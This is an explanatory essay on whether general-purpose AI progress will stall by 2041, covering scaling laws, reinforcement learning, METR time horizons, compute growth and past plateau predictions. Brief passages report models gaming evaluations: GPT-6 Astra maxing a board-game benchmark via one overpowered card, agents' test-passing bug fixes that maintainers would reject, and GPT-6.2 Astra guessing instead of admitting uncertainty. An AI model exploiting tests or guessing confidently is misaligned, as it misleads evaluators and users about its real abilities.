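# Will general-purpose AI stall by 2041, and what would a slowdown mean for society?

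## What a stall would be, and how AI has improved so far

General-purpose AI means computer systems that can do many kinds of intellectual work, including writing, programming, translation and image analysis, rather than a single task such as playing chess. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are familiar examples. Each is built around a large language model, a program that has learned its abilities from a very large body of text. These models have improved quickly since about 2020, and technology companies are building data centres largely because they expect the improvement to continue.

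Whether general-purpose AI will stall by 2041 is an open question. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically. The answer matters well outside the AI industry. For example, a child who started school in 2026 will be looking for work around 2041, and whoever plans that child's education has to make assumptions about what machines will be able to do by then.

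### Four meanings of "slowdown"

People use the word for at least four different situations, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for another.

In a *stall*, or plateau, the abilities of the best systems stay roughly the same for years. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), compares this with the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed steeply from 1930 to 1960 and then settled at about 500 knots, because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound. In a *slowdown* in the strict sense, abilities keep improving, but clearly more slowly than before. The paper compares this with the discovery of antibiotics, which had a golden era from the 1940s to the 1960s and became harder once researchers had found what the existing methods could easily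 find.

Developers or governments may also hold development back on purpose. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down to study its systems more carefully as they get close to improving themselves. Such restraint could cause a stall or slowdown in ability. Hobbs and colleagues list public caution and government policy among the possible causes of a stall, along with technical limits and a fall in investment. People can reverse a decision to hold back.

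Lastly, AI's abilities may improve while their *diffusion*, or spread through firms, public bodies and households, is slow. In the same 2025 statement, OpenAI called the gap between what AI can do and what most people do with it "immense". The lag varies widely by trade. According to Bengio and colleagues, software developers took up AI coding assistants within one to four years of release, whereas diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often need a further three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. An observer in a hospital could therefore easily conclude that AI had stalled while it was still improving.

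It is just as easy to mistake continued economic change for continued technical progress. In the stall that Hobbs and colleagues describe, firms go on adopting and adapting existing systems, so the economy might change for years after the technology had stopped improving. Similarly, far more people fly now than in 1960, though planes travel at about the same speed. Adoption and technical progress are still connected, since customers' payments help to finance further research, and disappointing returns could lead investors to withdraw.

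### How developers build a model

A language model is a neural network, a structure of many simple calculating units whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During *pretraining*, the network processes a very large body of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability the network assigns to the tokens that actually came next. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

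*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that rule, GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three hundred times as much.

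*Pretraining loss*, also known as log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was one in ten, the loss is about 2.3, and if it was one in two, the loss is about 0.7. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a long text.

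A pretrained model can continue any text plausibly, but a plausible continuation may not solve a problem. Developers therefore add later stages of training, and *reinforcement learning* has become the most important of these for difficult tasks. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person rewards the good results, and training makes the steps that led to a reward more likely. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It has produced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem by writing intermediate steps before they answer. Generating this extra text uses more compute for each question.

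*Algorithmic progress* means improvements in method that give the same ability for less compute. For example, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any increase on the network, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as the older Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion and used about four times the text, and it did better on a large range of tests. Across the field, according to Hobbs and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a factor of nearly three each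 year.

### The scaling law

Pretraining loss falls in a remarkably regular way as compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the relation, known as a scaling law, in a simple form:

loss = floor + constant × compute^(−a)

The floor is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the part of language that no reader could predict, such as the name a novelist picks for a minor character. The rest is reducible loss, and the exponent *a* determines how fast it shrinks.

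If *a* is 0.05, as Kaplan and colleagues estimated for compute, then ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21 per cent, and a thousand times by about 29 per cent. Halving the reducible loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, or roughly a million times.

Steady gains therefore require inputs to multiply each year. If compute grows fivefold every year, as it recently has for the most compute-intensive models, the reducible loss in this example falls by about 8 per cent a year. If a developer instead adds the same fixed amount of compute each year, the gains shrink. Going from one unit to two cuts the reducible loss by 3.4 per cent, but going from ten units to eleven cuts it by only 0.5 per cent. The method works as well as before, but the extra unit is a smaller proportional increase.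 Better algorithms can partly replace growth in compute, because a method that does the same work with a third of the compute is worth as much as three times the chips.

The exponent of 0.05 is illustrative. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula without a floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) re-examines six models of different sizes from the Pythia family and finds that leaving out the floor changes the fitted exponent, in this case the one for model size, by nearly a factor of two. With an exponent of 0.1, tenfold compute would cut the reducible loss by about 21 per cent, and halving it would take about a thousand times the compute, compared with about a million times at 0.05. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that each doubling of the model or of its data lowers the loss by only a few per cent.

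The formula is a regularity in past measurements, so forecasts based on it may fail at scales nobody has tried. It also predicts loss rather than ability, and a small reduction in loss can bring a large gain in what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company fitted a law of this form to models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. Yet GPT-4 scored around the top 10 per cent of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had been in the bottom 10 per cent, and nobody could have predicted that jump from a loss curve. Diminishing returns in loss therefore do not by themselves prove diminishing returns in ability.

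### From larger models to agents

Until 2023, most improvement came from larger pretraining runs. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT series used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. In the worked example, an increase of that size cuts the reducible loss by about a fifth. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the high point of this approach.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern by using less pretraining compute than the model before it. Another hundredfold increase would have required a pretraining run of about 10²⁷ FLOP. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, gives two reasons for the pause. First, OpenAI could not spare the chips, which it needed to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You, a data analyst at the research group Epoch AI, estimated that a run of that size would have occupied about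 half of the company's chips for three months. Second, researchers had found a more efficient way to turn compute into performance. Meanwhile, some commentators had declared that progress was over, as others had before them.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning was a cheaper way to improve models. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model. On the 2024 papers of the AIME, a fifteen-question examination for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had solved 12 per cent of the problems on average. With one attempt at each, o1 solved 74 per cent. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that results improved smoothly both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. Developers therefore had two more ways to use compute, with different limits from those of pretraining,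 and they had hardly begun to use either.

AI has improved faster since reasoning models arrived, at least on tasks where computers can mark the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds this acceleration on three of four measures, all three concentrated in mathematics and programming, and cautions that other kinds of work may not have seen the same gain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that language scores also rose during 2025, but that there are growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

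By then developers had begun to turn reasoning models into *agents*. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a computer for running programs, and software that lets it plan, act, look at the result and try again. Unlike a chatbot, which returns an answer, an agent can carry a job through many steps with little supervision. Between February and June 2026, four new models in turn took the top place on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark results. In November, according to Globaia, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, though METR added that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

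In December 2026 the strongest models open to the public are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They work alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof is computer-checked, although a mathematician disputes the credit for the method. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026), GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer in 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. But GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial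 Analysis, November 2026). It also controlled a simulated robot in the same firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), and succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

### Four scenarios for 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adopts four OECD scenarios for how AI could progress by 2030. Each describes the best systems at that point and what would have to happen to produce them.

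| Scenario | The best systems in 2030 | What it assumes | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human support; cannot robustly learn new skills | Larger training runs and reasoning hit limits, or compute or investment falls short, and no major new method appears | Passenger aircraft speed after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for well-defined computer tasks of hours or days; physical work only in controlled places | Scaling still pays, but less than before; reasoning spreads poorly to new fields; investors see lower returns | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
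| Progress continues | Expert collaborators on many digital tasks that take people a month; some learning on the job | Compute and data keep growing without substantial limits before 2030; developers overcome present weaknesses | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive work; still behind in most physical work | Scaling continues or quickens, with breakthroughs in method and growing help from AI in building AI | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

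Hobbs and colleagues attach no probabilities to the four, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace. In favour of a stall, the paper cites signs that larger pretraining runs already bring smaller gains than developers had hoped, and the chance that training in reasoning will not carry over from mathematics and coding to other work. Against a stall, it cites the record of algorithmic progress, since that progress would have to stop almost completely. Even disappointing returns from scaling would probably bring some improvement, which would mean a slowdown rather than a stall. By the paper's reasoning, a stall would therefore require more to go wrong at once than a slowdown would.

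The scenarios also rest on evidence up to October 2025 and are already partly out of date. In the OECD's stall scenario for 2030, the best systems succeed about half the time on software tasks that take an expert four hours. By April 2026 METR had measured roughly 17 hours on this scale, according to Globaia, though METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as less reliable. In mathematics, the systems of late 2026 have surpassed even the "slows" scenario, in which systems in 2030 can solve problems that take an expert about 17 days. The cautious scenarios still look like a fair description of robotics. A stall could still begin in any year, but one beginning now would leave the world with much stronger systems than those in the OECD's scenario.

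A more serious limitation is that the scenarios end in 2030, eleven years before 2041, and the constraints on AI's growth may take effect in those years. Bengio and colleagues judge that the inputs to AI could keep growing at their present exponential rates until around 2030, when the largest models might use some 3,000 times more compute than at the time of their report. Hobbs and colleagues expect the supply of electric power to begin limiting growth at about the same date. Fivefold growth every year from now until 2041 would multiply compute about thirty billion times, and neither group suggests that this is feasible. The four paths can also follow one another. Progress might slow for several years until someone finds a better method, or it might continue to 2030 and stall in 2033 when money or electricity runs short, much as passenger aircraft got faster for thirty years and then stopped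 gaining speed.

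## The view that current methods will soon level off

Some researchers expect AI to level off well before electricity or money runs short, because they think the methods behind its recent progress are nearly exhausted. Though they disagree about what should come next, they broadly agree that larger models and longer training mostly improve what language models already do well and do little for some other abilities, such as learning on the job.

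### The argument against scaling

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this argument early, in a March 2022 article claiming that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was "hitting a wall". He was criticizing scaling, by which he means adding data and compute without fundamentally changing a model's architecture, the arrangement of its calculating units. In a later essay, *CONFIRMED*, he recalled arguing in the 2022 article that scaling alone would not cure hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, or weakness at abstraction. Marcus concludes that language models are the wrong route to machine intelligence and that researchers need a better one, but he does not rule out intelligent machines.

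In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker observes that small recent models often beat large older ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5 per cent as many parameters. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026), Hooker plotted two years of submissions to a public ranking of open models and found that such cases form a systematic trend. Hooker also stresses that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not ability.

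These comparisons are good evidence of algorithmic progress but weaker evidence that size has stopped helping, because the small model in each pair is also the newer one. Separating the two effects would require comparing a small and a large model from the same year, trained with the same methods. Hooker's evidence also gives a reason to doubt a stall, because if better methods can replace so much compute, a shortage of compute is less of an obstacle.

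Hooker also sat on the twelve-member panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that assesses the field every five years. The panel published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, in November 2026. According to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel warns that although scaling drove the main advances of the past five years, new high-quality data is running short and compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

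That forecast is about methods, and the panel does not predict a stall. Its last takeaway, which Smith (2026) reproduces in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, is that the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did if the current pace continues. Marcus and the AI100 panel can therefore agree that plain scaling is running out and still have very different expectations for 2031. Anyone who predicts a stall because scaling is ending also has to show either that the replacement methods are close to their limits or that none of them can provide some necessary ability.

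### Learning from experience

A person in a new job usually gets better at it within weeks. A language model's parameters normally stop changing when training ends, so anything it learns later has to fit into the text it is working on or into notes it keeps. Critics see this as a basic gap, because most jobs involve knowledge that nobody has written down.

Epoch AI tested whether models improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it needs little spatial reasoning. The part used in the test takes an experienced player two to four hours, and a player can complete up to 21 objectives. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports the first results, from July. Each model received the rulebook, a card database and a map, played 10 or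 30 games, and was told that only the last fifth would count. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 games. All three completed far fewer objectives than an expert human player, who completed 20.

The models took too much fatigue, the game's form of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and lasted roughly 15 rounds a day. Random play took 3.5 points and lasted about five rounds, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and lasted fewer than eight. The models also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, although the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Written advice from an experienced player gained them only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later had a larger effect.

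The flat result lasted about three months. Epoch AI revised the test to separate learning from initial skill. A model's learning score is its best result in the last two of ten games, minus its best result when it plays only two games. In July those scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra games in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch AI reported that month that GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player in a comparison group had used the same card. Epoch AI has since banned it, and finds that frontier models now average above the median human player.

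How much this answers the critics depends on what they mean by learning. The models improved by writing better notes, which is different from the lasting change in skill that a person gains through practice, and EBR-bench does not test for that change. However, an outside audit by Generality Labs concluded that the set-up probably understates what models can learn, partly because of how it handles their notes and memory. A modest ability to learn from experience that appeared within three months is a much weaker reason to expect a plateau than a general inability would have been.

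### Few examples, unfamiliar problems and reliability

Language models need far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, whereas people often pick up a new game or tool after a few attempts. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize, tests whether models can learn this quickly. It places a model in an unfamiliar interactive environment and counts the actions the model takes to find a solution, so a model that succeeds only after long trial and error scores badly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline. This seriously weakens the claim that models cannot learn from little experience, although Astra had already been through an enormous amount of training.

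The same benchmark is also relevant to transfer, the use of old knowledge on new kinds of problem. The software around the model made a large difference to the results. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports 62.7 per cent on the standard test and a near-perfect score with a customised set-up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9 per cent. Needing a better tool is different from being unable to do the task at all, although a critic could say that people had supplied part of the missing ability.

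Developers do not publish what they train on, so it is often hard to tell whether a model is transferring skills to an unfamiliar task or already knows the task from training. Epoch AI took the July board-game result as a sign that models remained fairly limited by their training, and added that focused training could plausibly raise the scores. The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to explain by familiarity, because no training text contained proofs of problems that were still open. But the transfer they show is within a field that developers have trained on heavily, so critics can still doubt that it extends to management or plumbing.

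The best-supported complaint about current models is that they are unreliable. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* collects examples from early 2026. The best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1 per cent of the time, against 90.1 per cent for people. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, 42 of 53 models advised walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. According to Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), agents now fix 96 per cent of the bugs in a standard software test, but METR found that the people who maintain the programs would have rejected about half of the passing fixes it showed them. The newest models may do better on some of these tests.

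Small failures matter more as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it finishes a task of 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time. But the same arithmetic also weakens the case for a plateau. At 99 per cent per step, the agent has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent, one of about 690. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would look like a plateau on a test of single steps, lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Unreliability is therefore a reason to distrust today's systems with important work, but by itself it is weak evidence about whether they are still improving.

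### How much reinforcement learning yields

Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress since 2024, so its limits matter if the gains from pretraining are nearly exhausted. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published results to compare the gains from using more compute for reinforcement learning with the gains from using more compute to answer each question. To match the gain from 100 times as much compute per question, a developer typically needs about 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Since 10,000 is 100 squared, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings about half the gain of a tenfold increase in compute per question.

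Ord attributes the impressive early gains to a very low starting point. A developer who spends almost nothing on a kind of training can multiply that spending by 10,000, but cannot do so again once that training takes up a large share of the budget. Most later gains would then have to come from longer thinking, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

Part of the explanation is that a model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. During pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token in the text. In reinforcement learning on a long task, it may generate a million tokens and then receive a single result, pass or fail. That result carries at most one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. On this basis, Ord estimates in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of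 RL for Frontier Models* that frontier reinforcement learning yields about a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds that for most of training the result carries much less than one bit. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts gets on average only about 0.08 bits from each, because failure was nearly certain.

Reinforcement learning is inefficient, but this does not prove that progress will hit a ceiling. If it only needed a fixed multiple of the compute, its performance curve would start at a higher level of compute but could rise just as steeply. Returns would diminish faster only if the inefficiency grew as training proceeded, which may happen as tasks get longer. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI notes that the scaling data are thin, that methods have probably become more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models, and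 that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to do tasks that it could not have done before, however long it thought. One bit of information about whether a proof is correct may also be more useful than many bits about which word usually follows another.

### An S-curve in METR's data

Marcus and Hooker argue mainly from what models lack or cost. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, looked for a plateau in measured performance, using METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR had plotted the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and found nearly a straight line, which means the horizon had grown exponentially, doubling every seven months since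 2019.

Ge and colleagues took the 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a different curve:

horizon = ceiling × σ(a × date + b), where σ(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x)

The function σ is called a sigmoid, and its graph is a stretched S. When x is far below zero, σ(x) is almost equal to e^x, so the early part of the curve is practically exponential. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, x = 0, where it reaches half its ceiling. After that it keeps rising, but more and more slowly. METR had also considered a sigmoid and placed the inflection point far in the future. In the new fit, the inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

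Their second model offers a reason for the bend. It treats ability as the product of two technologies:

horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without special reasoning training, and "reasoning" is what that training adds. Each follows its own sigmoid over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models that lack the training. Ge and colleagues multiply the two terms because reasoning helps strong models much more than weak ones. In their fit, the base curve passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released a preview of o1, and the reasoning curve was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

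Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about such products. When three sigmoids with well-separated inflection points are multiplied, each at first grows like e^x, so the product grows like e^(3x). The product grows roughly like e^(2x) after the first curve levels off, like e^x after the second does, and hardly at all after the third. On a plot like METR's, this growth appears as a line that bends gradually downwards, which is easy to mistake for a straight line when the points are few and noisy. If new inventions keep adding sigmoids as old ones flatten, the line can stay straight indefinitely, or even steepen, as it did when reasoning models arrived.

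A long exponential record could therefore come from a single process with no limit in sight, or from a series of methods that each leveled off but were always replaced in time to keep progress going. If the second explanation is right, METR's extrapolation depends on breakthroughs continuing to arrive at their past rate.

### How the S-curve has fared

Ge and colleagues tested their curves on the same 15 AI models they had fitted them to, so a good score isn't evidence that the curves predict well. They acknowledge this, and present their work as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast rather than a rebuttal.

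They also measured the simple sigmoid's errors in raw time, which gives the newest models nearly all the influence. If a curve misses a newer model's two-hour horizon by 10 per cent, the error is 12 minutes, or 144 when squared. If it puts an older model's two-second horizon at 20 seconds, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but the error is only 0.3 minutes, or 0.09 when squared. The first error counts 1,600 times as much as the second. As a result, a few releases in 2025 largely determined where the bend fell.

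On this measure, the simple sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted its line to logarithms, where a 10 per cent miss counts the same at any task length, so the comparison favours the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. Their own two-part model had an error of 204, much worse than the simple sigmoid it was meant to explain.

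Later models provide a better test. Ge and colleagues state no ceiling, but a sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection. METR put OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at about an hour and a half, and GPT-5, released that August, at about two and a quarter hours. Doubling those figures gives an implied ceiling of between three and four and a half hours. By April 2026, two months after the paper, METR had measured roughly 17 hours. Measurements of that length are uncertain, but an error big enough to bring the true figure down to the implied ceiling is unlikely.

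METR's own trend was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level gives a time horizon of only about five hours by April 2026. The two-part model follows nearly the same path up to that summer, so it was too low by a similar margin.

This doesn't refute the theorem, which describes what happens once new methods stop arriving, and they may not have stopped. But if every surprise can count as one more sigmoid, no measurement can count as evidence against the argument. To make it testable, its supporters would have to say in advance what counts as a new method and how much more progress each existing one can produce. Ge and colleagues leave open whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

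### Earlier announcements of a plateau

Marcus's 2022 article pointed to real weaknesses, and hallucination has proved as persistent as Marcus expected. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, still guesses frequently. But the article was a poor guide to overall progress. GPT-4 appeared a year later and was so far ahead that it topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for about a year. No later model has led for even a third as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

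That long lead helps explain the next round of announcements, in late 2024. News reports described Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, as a smaller step forward than GPT-4 had been. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the age of scaling had given way to an age of "wonder and discovery". In a piece titled *19th December 2024*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that no large laboratory had made a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4. Marcus declared that the 2022 argument had been confirmed.

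The observation was largely correct. *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (Newport) recounts that companies had kept enlarging their models and were seeing smaller gains. But Sutskever had also said that everyone was looking for the next thing, and one candidate, the reasoning model o1, was already on sale. *Is AI progress slowing down?* (Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl, 2024) had called it premature to conclude that even model scaling was over.

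In early 2025 Marcus went further in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason*, listing the absence of GPT-5 among the signs of failure. OpenAI released Orion that February under the name GPT-4.5. It was very expensive to run and trailed much cheaper reasoning models in mathematics, which supported the complaint about pretraining. GPT-5 followed in August and disappointed many people who had expected another jump like the one to GPT-4. But this was poor evidence that scaling had stopped working, because OpenAI had cut the pretraining compute for GPT-5.

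About a year later GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. OpenAI credits large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. If that is accurate, pretraining was still contributing after many people had said it was finished, although the company has not said how much.

In each case the critics saw a real weakness or slowdown in one method but concluded too much about the whole field. They tended to judge by the latest flagship release, when the next source of improvement was already in use or in development. This record is a good reason to discount new claims that progress is levelling off, particularly those based on a single disappointing model.

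The failure of past predictions of a plateau does not prove that one will never come, because premature predictions would precede a real plateau too. Someone who had declared every year from 1930 that airliners had reached their top speed would have been wrong for three decades and then right. Suppose a stall has the same chance of beginning each year. If that chance were 50 per cent, the probability of five years without a stall would be about 3 per cent. If it were 10 per cent, the probability would be 59 per cent. The absence of a stall since 2022 is therefore strong evidence against the view that one was imminent, but hardly any evidence against the view that one was unlikely in any given year. Yet a 10 per cent chance each year adds up to a 79 per cent chance that a stall begins within the next fifteen years. The true annual chance may not be 10 per cent, or the same every year, and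 it would rise if compute stopped growing, because that growth has helped researchers find and exploit each new method.

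## The view that progress will slow when compute stops multiplying

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Compute can't keep growing that fast for long, which is a reason to expect slower progress even if current methods have no flaw and AI's abilities have no ceiling. Under the scaling law, a developer who adds the same number of chips each year gains less each time. People who hold this view therefore predict a slowdown rather than a stall, and most expect it to begin between about 2028 and 2030.

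The industry also began with a one-time reserve of manufacturing capacity and data, as Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch quickly to designs better suited to AI. Vast quantities of digital text already existed too. Once developers have used up this reserve, further growth depends on new factories, power stations and data.

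### A scale-up that might take until 2045 to repeat

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the hardware and cost of AI training, worked out in 2025 how large the change could be. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia chips with a combined peak of about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A data centre for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations a second in 2026. On these figures, the computing power of training systems grew about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

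Better chips explain only part of the growth in compute, because the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The rest came from higher spending. A leading training system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. At the same pace, it would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become much more capable by then.

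If spending levels off after 2028, compute grows only as fast as chips improve, which is 1.4-fold a year. From 2022 to 2028, compute would have multiplied by 3.55⁶, or about 2,000. Another 2,000-fold increase at the slower rate would take ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4, or about 22.6 years, until roughly 2050. After readers objected that the largest companies would keep getting richer, Nesov accepted a faster path in which spending also rises by about 10 per cent a year. Compute then grows about 1.55-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase is complete around 2045.

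On that faster path, compute in 2041 would be about 300 times its 2028 level, compared with about 14 million times at the old rate. Those thirteen years would bring as much scaling as four and a half years did before.

The assumption about chips could be wrong in either direction. Chipmakers fund research from growing sales, so if AI spending levels off, chips might improve more slowly. But much of what developers now pay is Nvidia's profit, and competition could cut the cost of a training system by perhaps 60 per cent, a one-time gain equal to nearly three years of ordinary improvement. The whole projection also depends on AI failing to earn enough to justify still larger investments. Nesov does not particularly expect that failure, but cannot rule it out.

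### Building times and training times

Larger projects also take longer. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long projects take from planning to model release at different levels of investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
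| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, wait to see what it earns, and then decide about the next one, so longer lead times slow growth. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and this stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035. Epoch AI is confident that longer lead times slow growth, but much less confident about how much. A determined company can build faster than usual, as xAI did in one of Epoch AI's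 own examples when it built its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years.

The delay has not yet appeared in the leading companies' spending. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the 2.2-fold trend used as the starting point for the lead-time estimate. One possible reason is that a developer can take over chips that others would have used, without waiting for more to be built. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. They can keep growing this way only until they use most of the world's AI compute.

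Longer training runs are another source of compute growth with a foreseeable limit. Frontier runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But a developer gains nothing from a run so long that a competitor can start later, with better chips and algorithms, and still finish ahead.

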